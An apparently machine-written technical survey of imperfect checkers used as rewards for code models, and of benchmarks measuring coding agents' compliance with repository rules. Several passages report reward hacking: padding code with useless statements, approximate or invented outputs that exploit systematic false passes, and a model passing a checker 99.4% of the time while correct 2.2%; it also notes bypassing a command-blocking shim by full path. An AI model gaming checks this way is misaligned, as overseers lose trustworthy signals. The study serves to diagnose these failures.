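Kadam's review found that only 70 of 628 studies on code quality measured a technique's effect on any quality dimension other than its target. Among results where the technique improved its target, nearly three in ten did not include functional correctness. The review lists several cases of gaming, including repairs that satisfied the analyser but not human reviewers and models that learned to emit trivial code.

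Kadam found a similar effect in experiments that involved no training. When a model repeatedly revised its code to fix issues the analyser reported, the number of issues fell further than with sampling. But a judge rated the revised code lower for every model, and functional success on one benchmark fell by up to 10 points compared with a single attempt.

### Why the pattern of errors matters

A checker that is wrong 5% of the time can be nearly harmless or quite destructive as a reward, depending on which answers it gets wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which affect correct or incorrect answers regardless of their content, from systematic errors, which depend on something in the answer, such as a keyword.

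Random errors mostly weaken the signal. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, let $\rho^+$ be the rate of false passes and $\rho^-$ the rate of false fails. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant $\rho^+$ drops out. If the checker randomly passes 20% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones, the gap in average reward between good and bad answers shrinks to 0.7 of its true size, but good answers still score higher on average. The model can't learn to exploit these errors, because nothing it writes makes a random false pass more likely.

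When a checker consistently passes code that it should fail, the model can learn to write that code. The variable checker, as printed in IFCodeEvolve, accepts the bare annotation `best: int`, so a model that writes this line will pass every time, and training will make the line more common.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by adding them to a perfect checker. With the perfect checker, two models learned to add and subtract decimal numbers correctly about 90% of the time. Random errors slowed the learning but barely changed the final result. Systematically rejecting some correct answers had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese.

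Systematic false passes were worse. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the models soon gave approximate answers that nearly always passed, and then stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models also levelled off below their potential. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python code followed by an invented output, and their true success rate fell almost to zero.

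The two words had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A model can say "Certainly" and still do the sum, but writing code that it couldn't run took the place of doing the sum. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the average true advantage of the responses that contain a pattern $t$:

$$C(t) = \operatorname{mean}\{A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\}$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage the response $y$ would have with a perfect checker. Patterns that were common from the start led to collapse when their $C(t)$ was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative $C(t)$ mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

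The checker's initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of how well the trained models would perform. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct value. The checker made fewer errors, but the models ended up worse, apparently because the reward pushed their answers in one direction.

These experiments used arithmetic, and Egashira and colleagues list code generation as a next step. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies false passes that occur naturally in a set of tests for code. It also points out that false passes limit the success rate repeated sampling can reach, no matter how many attempts are made. Using a checker to pick the best of several answers, the natural alternative to training, has the same weakness.

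### Reward curves can't reveal the problem

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training on an imperfect checker makes a model worse. Let $p$ be the share of answers that pass and $q$ the share of those passes that are false. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

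So correctness falls whenever $p\,dq/dt$ is larger than $(1-q)\,dp/dt$. For example, if the pass rate rises from 60% to 80% while the share of passes that are false rises from 10% to 40%, correct answers fall from 54% to 48%, even though the reward has increased.

Two effects determine whether the share of false passes grows. First, training makes the model more likely to produce answers similar to those that passed, so false passes are reinforced more as they become more common. Second, what the model learns from correct answers may make false passes more or less likely. If practice at writing assignments to `best` makes pointless assignments spread faster than useful ones, the share of false passes will grow.

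The result therefore depends on what share of the passes are false at the start. In a small simulation, correctness improved throughout when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that you can't tell from the training record alone whether this is happening. The record contains prompts, answers and verdicts, and would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct. A longer record from the same checker doesn't help. Someone has to inspect some of the accepted answers for correctness.

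They tested this with a small language model that had to replace a row of digits according to given rules. The checker read only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right ending. After ordinary GRPO training, the model passed the checker 99.4% of the time but was correct only 2.2% of the time. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to discourage false passes during training, the model was correct 95.2% of the time. The test was severe because they had taught the model to produce false passes before reinforcement learning started, but the result suggests that a small amount of auditing may be enough.

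CALIF seems to work without an audit, but it too relies on outside information, because it assumes that the model was already good at answering requests before training. The equivalent for a code model would be to measure how likely a program is given the task without its constraints. This might penalise contorted code, but many of IFCodeEvolve's constraints rule out the natural solution, so even the best compliant program would be unlikely.

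### Padding

Functional tests give code a safeguard that most text, including the flower shop example, lacks. An empty function or a string of keywords fails the tests, and in IFCodeEvolve's combined reward it earns at most 1 point out of 4. Code-generating models trained on constraints and tests together are therefore unlikely to stop doing the task altogether.

But tests don't penalise code that has no effect on the result. This function returns the larger of two numbers, defines `best` and has exactly one `if`:

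```python
def larger(a, b):
    best = None
    if a is None: pass
    return max(a, b)
```

It passes every test and both checkers, so it earns the full 4 points, the same as a function that uses `best` to hold the larger number. If a group contains only these two kinds of answer, GRPO does not favour the useful one.

Whether padding counts as hacking depends on the constraint. Some of IFCodeEvolve's problems are hard to solve without padding, such as the one that requires a global variable the program doesn't need. A model trained on many such problems may reasonably learn that users want padding.

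The experiments of Egashira and colleagues suggest that padding shouldn't make functional success collapse, because padded code can still work. But when a useless `best` replaces a useful one, the share of answers that follow the instruction as intended could fall while both scores rise. Padding has to appear before training can reinforce it, but it can be rare. If a model pads one answer in a thousand, a single pass over IFCodeEvolve's 4,241 problems with eight answers each would contain about 34 padded answers. When a padded answer is the only one in its group to pass, GRPO gives it an especially large advantage.

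Huang and colleagues report pass rates for their trained models, all of which count a padded answer as a success. Their LLM judge might penalise padding in some cases, but its questions cover individual constraints, not whether the code makes sense. The published results therefore don't show how much of the improvement is padding. The code-quality experiments don't show this either, because they concern problems such as missing annotations and injection flaws, not variables that the user asked for by name.

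One way to measure padding would be to delete each statement in turn and rerun the tests. In the function above, the tests still pass when either `best = None` or the `if` is deleted, so neither contributes to the task. If a function instead sets `best = a`, replaces it with `b` if `b` is larger, and returns `best`, deleting either the assignment or the `if` makes a test fail. Comparing the share of removable statements before and after training, on the same constrained prompts, would show whether the model had learned to pad. The count would have to exclude docstrings and type annotations, which are not meant to affect the result.

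The deletion test would work better as a measurement than as part of the reward, for the same reason that Guo and colleagues keep their traps separate. A model trained to pass it could set `best = 0` and return `max(a, b) + best`. Deleting the assignment would then break the program, but the variable would still be useless. An ordinary static check may be enough for padding that never runs, since REAL's detector already reports unreachable code.

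## Checkers for coding agents and repository rules (2026)

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a whole project over many steps. The user may ask only for a bug fix, but established projects usually have rules for how contributors write, test and submit code. Many projects now put these rules in files for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 98.2% of these instruction sets contain at least one rule, and the median set is 818 words long. Rules concern the code and related files in 88.7% of projects, the workflow in 85.4%, and the agent's own behaviour in 79.3%.

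Checking whether a coding agent follows a repository's rules is harder than checking a single function. The user's prompt may not mention a rule, so the agent has to find it in the project's documents. Many rules apply only in some situations. For example, a rule about docstrings doesn't apply to a change that touches none. Other rules concern the agent's actions, such as running the tests before committing changes. The final code doesn't show whether the agent did this, so the checker needs the trajectory, the record of what the agent did.

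Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark SWE-CC to test this in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. They started from the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports with functional tests. Claude Opus 5 read the projects' documentation for contributors and extracted 1,759 rules, of which 989 covered things that would leave evidence in an agent's run. The researchers dropped 166 recommendations and kept the 823 mandatory rules. The same model then wrote a checker for each rule, averaging 43 lines of code.

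Most of the checkers (684) read the finished files or the commit messages. Another 66 compare the project before and after the change. For example, a regression test should fail on the old code and pass on the new, so the checker needs both versions. The other 73 read the agent's trajectory. Each checker evaluates only what the agent wrote or changed, since the agent isn't responsible for earlier violations.

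### Met, broken or not applicable

Each checker has two parts. The precondition finds the things that the rule applies to, and the post-condition tests whether they comply. For example, scikit-learn requires contributors who deprecate something, meaning that they mark it for later removal, to list it in the project's API reference. In simplified form, the checker works like this:

```python
def deprecation_listed(run):
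    if not run.newly_deprecated:            # precondition
        return "not applicable"
    if run.edited("API reference list"):    # post-condition
        return "met"
    return "broken"
```

Most bug fixes don't deprecate anything. Suppose 4 out of 100 do, and the agent updates the list in only one of those four. It followed the rule in 25% of the cases where the rule applied. If "not applicable" counted as a pass, its score would be 97%, and an agent that never updated the list would get 96%.

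The same thing would happen to the benchmark as a whole. Only about a quarter of a project's rules apply in a typical run, and agents followed about 57% of those. Counting the rules that don't apply as passes would raise the score to about 89%.

SWE-CC leaves "not applicable" results out of the compliance rate. It also leaves out rules that apply but that the checker can't decide, perhaps because a file doesn't parse or the rule requires a full test run. By the published counts, about 17% of applicable rules go undecided, as do almost three quarters of the applicable rules on general code quality.

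Rules that ban an action are a slight problem for this scheme. For example, SymPy has its own command for running tests, and one checker looks for agents that call pytest directly. An agent that uses SymPy's command is marked "not applicable" instead of "met", so this checker can only lower the score. Only nine of the 823 checkers work this way.

### How reliable are the checkers?

Claude Opus 5 also wrote test cases for its checkers. Each checker normally had at least three: one that follows the rule, one that breaks it, and one where the rule doesn't apply. If a checker got any of them wrong, the model revised it. As in AutoIF, the checkers and their tests can share a mistake.

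Two software engineers independently reviewed a sample of 150 checkers. They agreed on 94% of the verdicts and accepted 87.2% on average, after weighting for the size of each project's rule set. About one checker in eight is probably wrong in some way, and Dang and colleagues didn't correct any after the review. Most of the faults are preconditions that are too broad, so a checker may apply a rule where it doesn't belong. Such a checker would also be used more often than it should, which gives it more influence on the scores than its share of the 823 checkers.

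Dang and colleagues label 529 of the checkers approximate because the documentation leaves some room for interpretation. Django contributors, for example, are supposed to write the first line of a commit message in the past tense. The checker accepts a verb if it ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms such as "made". This crude test agreed with a human reader on 99.6% of 3,661 commit messages. Using only the 294 exact checkers changes the agents' compliance rates by at most 4.7 percentage points, so the approximations don't seem to account for the results.

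### What the agents did

Dang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. They ran each model in two scaffolds, which are programs that let a model run commands and edit files. The agent had to fix a bug, commit its changes and write a description for the project's maintainers. The prompt gave the address of the project's rules and told the agent to read them first.

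The agents fixed the bug in about 83% of runs but broke 43.1% of the applicable rules. (Dang and colleagues also report 7.7 violations out of 22.6 applicable rules in an average successful run, or 34%. That figure is lower mainly because the 22.6 includes rules without a verdict.)

Many of the agents never saw the rules. They tried to open the documentation in only 28.9% of runs, and actually got text from it in 12.6%. In a second setting, the researchers put the rules in a local file and told the agent to read it. Compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points, to about 66%, while the share of bugs fixed barely changed. These are the compliance rates in the OpenHands scaffold:

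| Kind of rule | Number of rules | Agent must find the rules | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and docstrings | 224 | 62% | 63% |
| Language and framework style | 163 | 84% | 86% |
| Tests | 160 | 71% | 75% |
| Special kinds of change, such as deprecations | 107 | 73% | 69% |
| Pull requests and release notes | 57 | 40% | 59% |
| Commits | 40 | 63% | 90% |
| Use of AI | 37 | 21% | 31% |
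| General code quality | 35 | 42% | 54% |

Supplying the rules helped most with commits and release notes, where projects have conventions that a model can't guess. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids one. The rules made little difference to language style, probably because the models already write conventional Python.

The rules on AI use have a large effect on the headline figure. They make up less than 5% of the rules, but they apply to nearly every run, and the published counts imply that they account for about 39% of all violations. Without them, agents would have broken about a third of the applicable rules. Most of the AI-use violations are probably real, since disclosing the use of AI takes one sentence. But 18 of the checkers, most of them in this group, enforce rules that an agent working alone can't honestly meet because they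 concern a human contributor, such as a requirement that a person certify having read the change.

This also affects how to read the finding that 50.3% of violations in successful runs occurred before the final packaging of commits. Dang and colleagues give the example of not running the tests before committing. However, the trajectory group in their labelling guide also includes rules about disclosing how the work was done. If they used those labels to locate the violations, a good part of the 50.3% may be missing disclosures rather than workflow mistakes. A check of the final code alone would miss both kinds of violation.

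A more pointed reminder may work better than a long list. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), a generic reminder, a quotation of the rule, or one round of feedback raised compliance with disclosure and verification rules to between 77% and 100%. None of the three worked well for rules that required the agent to refuse the work or hand it to a person. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) also gives agents a project's norms in advance, and uses automated checks on 121 tasks to test whether this helps.

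Dang and colleagues cover only bug fixes, and 304 of the 823 rules never applied in any of the 8,000 runs. The results therefore provide little evidence about how agents handle deprecations, new features or large rewrites of documentation. They also didn't test Claude Opus 5, which wrote the checkers.

### Checks that run while the agent works

SWE-CC checks the run after it ends. An earlier system, *ContextCov* (Sharma, March 2026), checks the agent while it works and lets it correct itself. ContextCov splits an agent instruction file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule for backend tests only. One language model sorts the rules into types, and another writes the checks.

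The type of rule determines where the check runs. For rules about commands, ContextCov puts a small program with the same name as the real one, such as `npm`, where the shell will find it first. VS Code's instructions forbid `npm run compile`, so the substitute blocks that command, prints the rule, and passes permitted commands on to the real `npm`. An agent could get around this by using the real program's full path, but Sharma designed the system for agents that make mistakes, not malicious ones. For rules about code, ContextCov searches the syntax tree. For rules about which parts of a project may import which others, it builds a graph of the imports. It leaves rules that require an understanding of the design to an LLM judge, which can only issue warnings.

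Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The final code was free of detected violations in 88.3% of tasks, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the instruction file. The agent also fixed slightly more bugs, 57.3% compared with 53.0%, so the checks don't seem to have hindered bug fixing.

The 88.3% partly reflects the experiment's design, because the same checks provided both the feedback and the final scores, and an agent given up to five rounds of feedback from a checker should do better on that checker. When an LLM critic reviewed the final code instead, it found no violations in 30.1% of the results with ContextCov and 29.2% of those without it. Sharma suggests that the critic flagged other issues, which may be true, but the improvement still lacks independent confirmation.

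A third group of agents got feedback from an LLM critic and scored only 50.3%. This figure may be wrong, because the published table gives the group exactly the same clean rate and average number of violations under the executable checks as under the critic. Such a match is unlikely to occur by chance, so one set of results may have been copied into the wrong place.

ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm", it blocks three competing package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. People reviewed a sample of 384 violations that its checks reported in existing code and confirmed 82.8%, so about one in six was a false fail. Sharma argues that a developer can correct a false fail by making the rule clearer, while a violation that nobody notices stays in the code. This strictness is reasonable when a developer is around to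 intervene, but an agent working unattended might rewrite good code to satisfy a bad check.

### Scripts, judges and the order of actions

Two other benchmarks divide the checking between programs and language models. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) has agents build software over about seven turns of conversation. Each of its 100 projects has 91 constraints on average, some from a project file and some from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote scripts to verify the objective constraints, such as exact counts and keywords. A judge agent that can open files and run commands checked the rest.

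The best model, GLM-5.2, met 80.4% of the constraints, but it met every constraint in only 12.7% of turns. The scripts and the judge agents agreed with people about equally often, on 92.1% of 164 reviewed items for the scripts and 92.4% of 236 for the judges, though the judges had the harder items. The scripts were somewhat better at identifying broken constraints, with an F1 of 0.89 compared with 0.85 for the judges.

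Small checker errors add up here too. An average turn has 13 constraints, so if a checker wrongly failed each one 4% of the time, an agent that met every constraint would get a full pass on only 59% of turns.

Compliance also fell as the conversation went on, dropping for GLM-5.2 from 86% in the first two turns to 76% in the ninth and tenth. Constraints from the project file held up better than those from the user's messages, and changing an existing constraint caused more failures than adding a new one. A checker also has to track these changes, or it will penalise the agent for obeying the latest instruction.

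*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) adds 2,836 constraints to 358 tasks from real projects in several programming languages. Eight rule templates check things like which files changed, which commands the agent ran, and which modules the code imports. An LLM judge checks the constraints that the templates can't express. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline scaffold, met 70.1% of the constraints overall and met every constraint on 19.0% of tasks.

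ANCHOR also tests relations between constraints. Two constraints may both have to hold, one may have to come before the other, or one may take priority if they conflict. Agents found order the hardest, getting it right 46.7% of the time on average. For example, an agent might reproduce a bug only after fixing it, when the user wanted it reproduced first. The judge also agreed less with human reviewers on difficult questions of order and priority (kappa 0.69) than on items that a rule could verify (0.86). It sometimes accepted a run in which both actions appeared but in the wrong order. The trajectory records the sequence, so a program is the better choice whenever it can recognise the two actions.

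ANCHOR's verdicts are only pass or fail, which brings back the problem of rules that don't apply. GLM-5 in Cline passed every item on 6.3% of the tasks it failed to solve but on only 4.2% of those it solved. Zhu and colleagues note that an unsolved task can pass because the agent did nothing forbidden or because the condition in a rule never came up. Under the strict score, an agent also fails the task if it correctly gives up a low-priority constraint to protect a more important one.

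*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) scores models only on the rules that apply. All 12 models tested did worse on rules that go against their default behaviour, by an average of 5.81 percentage points.

### Can a model write the checker from a description?

Most of these systems need a model to turn a sentence into a working program. Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) tested this in November in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*. They took 113 existing checks from Android Lint, the standard linter for Android apps, and asked four models to recreate each one from only its plain-language description. They used the original developers' tests to see whether each new check worked. The models couldn't see these tests, since they might otherwise have written special cases to pass them instead of implementing the rule.

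With prompting alone, the best model produced a working check for 64.6% of the descriptions in five attempts. Most failures were programs that didn't compile, often because they called a function that Android Lint doesn't have. When models could consult the documentation and revise their work using compiler errors and messages from failed tests, the best result rose to 85.0%. That figure is probably optimistic for a new rule, because the developer doesn't yet have a test suite to produce those messages.

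Of the checks that compiled but failed the tests, 87% gave false passes, missing violations they should have reported. False fails may be more common than this suggests, because the relaxed tests don't always penalise extra reports. Still, the high rate of false passes is a bad sign for using such checks as rewards, because systematic false passes did the most damage in Egashira and colleagues' training experiments. SWE-CC's checkers seem to err more toward false fails, by applying rules too broadly.

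Fakorede and colleagues rejected 22 of 152 candidate rules because their descriptions left out something that the tests required. For example, the description of a rule about valid names for analytics events left the naming requirements to an external website. No model can write a correct checker from that description alone, and a person would have to look up the requirements.

### Enforcing a rule or training a model to follow it

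A project with a reliable checker for a rule can use it to stop an agent from breaking that rule. This works with any model, including one the project can't train, and the developers can change the check whenever the rule changes. It is clearly the better choice when a single violation could do serious damage, because it works even if the agent hasn't understood or read the rule.

Enforcement slows agents down, though, because every correction takes time. ContextCov raised the average time per task from 328 to 422 seconds. The checks also cover only rules that somebody can turn into a program, and more than half of the rules that Dang and colleagues extracted never became checkers. A model trained to follow rules might also respect some rules that no program can test.

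Only 12 of SWE-CC's 823 rules closely resemble a rule from another project, and some rules contradict each other, so training can't simply teach a model every project's rules. The model would have to learn to look for the rules, work out which ones apply, and follow them even when they differ from what it would write by default. This would be more useful than memorising one project's rules, such as Django's commit format. Agents tried to open the documentation in a low share of runs, which suggests there is a lot of room for improvement.

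SWE-CC, ContextCov, MTAC-IFBench, ANCHOR and the Android study used their checkers to evaluate agents or to give them feedback during a task. No published work has yet used any of these checkers as a training reward.

The closest experiment is *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which studies tool-using agents on tasks other than coding. It compiles written rules into a checker and uses the checker's verdicts to choose examples of bad behaviour for training. The share of trajectories with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and the checker intervened 78% less often at run time. Using the checker only to filter the training examples added little to the agents' success. Training also taught the agents to avoid some actions entirely. How to use the same verdicts in online reinforcement learning remains an open question.

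*Policy-Verified Self-Training* recommends keeping the checker in place after training, because it can also audit the agent. This seems right for repository rules as well, especially since a tenth of the trajectories in that experiment still contained a violation. Training would reduce how often the checker has to interrupt the agent, and enforcement would catch the remaining violations. The main risk is that training and enforcement share the checker's errors, so a model that has learned to exploit a faulty checker will also get past it at run time.

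SWE-CC's checkers would be fast enough for training, at about a fifth of a second or less per run on a laptop. Turning their verdicts into a reward is harder. Dang and colleagues describe two submissions. One is a one-line commit with no description, which meets all 6 rules that apply to it. The other includes a full description and a release note, and meets 23 of the 24 rules that apply. If the reward is the share of applicable rules met, the first scores 1 and the second 0.96, so training with GRPO would lead the agent to do as little as possible.

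Counting "not applicable" as a pass wouldn't help, because the fuller submission would still be the only one with a violation. Rewarding the number of rules met would reverse the order, but it would also reward agents for unnecessary changes that make more rules apply. It may be better to decide in advance what each task's submission must contain, such as a description and a release note, and to fail the related rules if a required part is missing. Files that don't parse should also count as failures during training, as they should for single functions. SWE-CC gives no verdict on such files.
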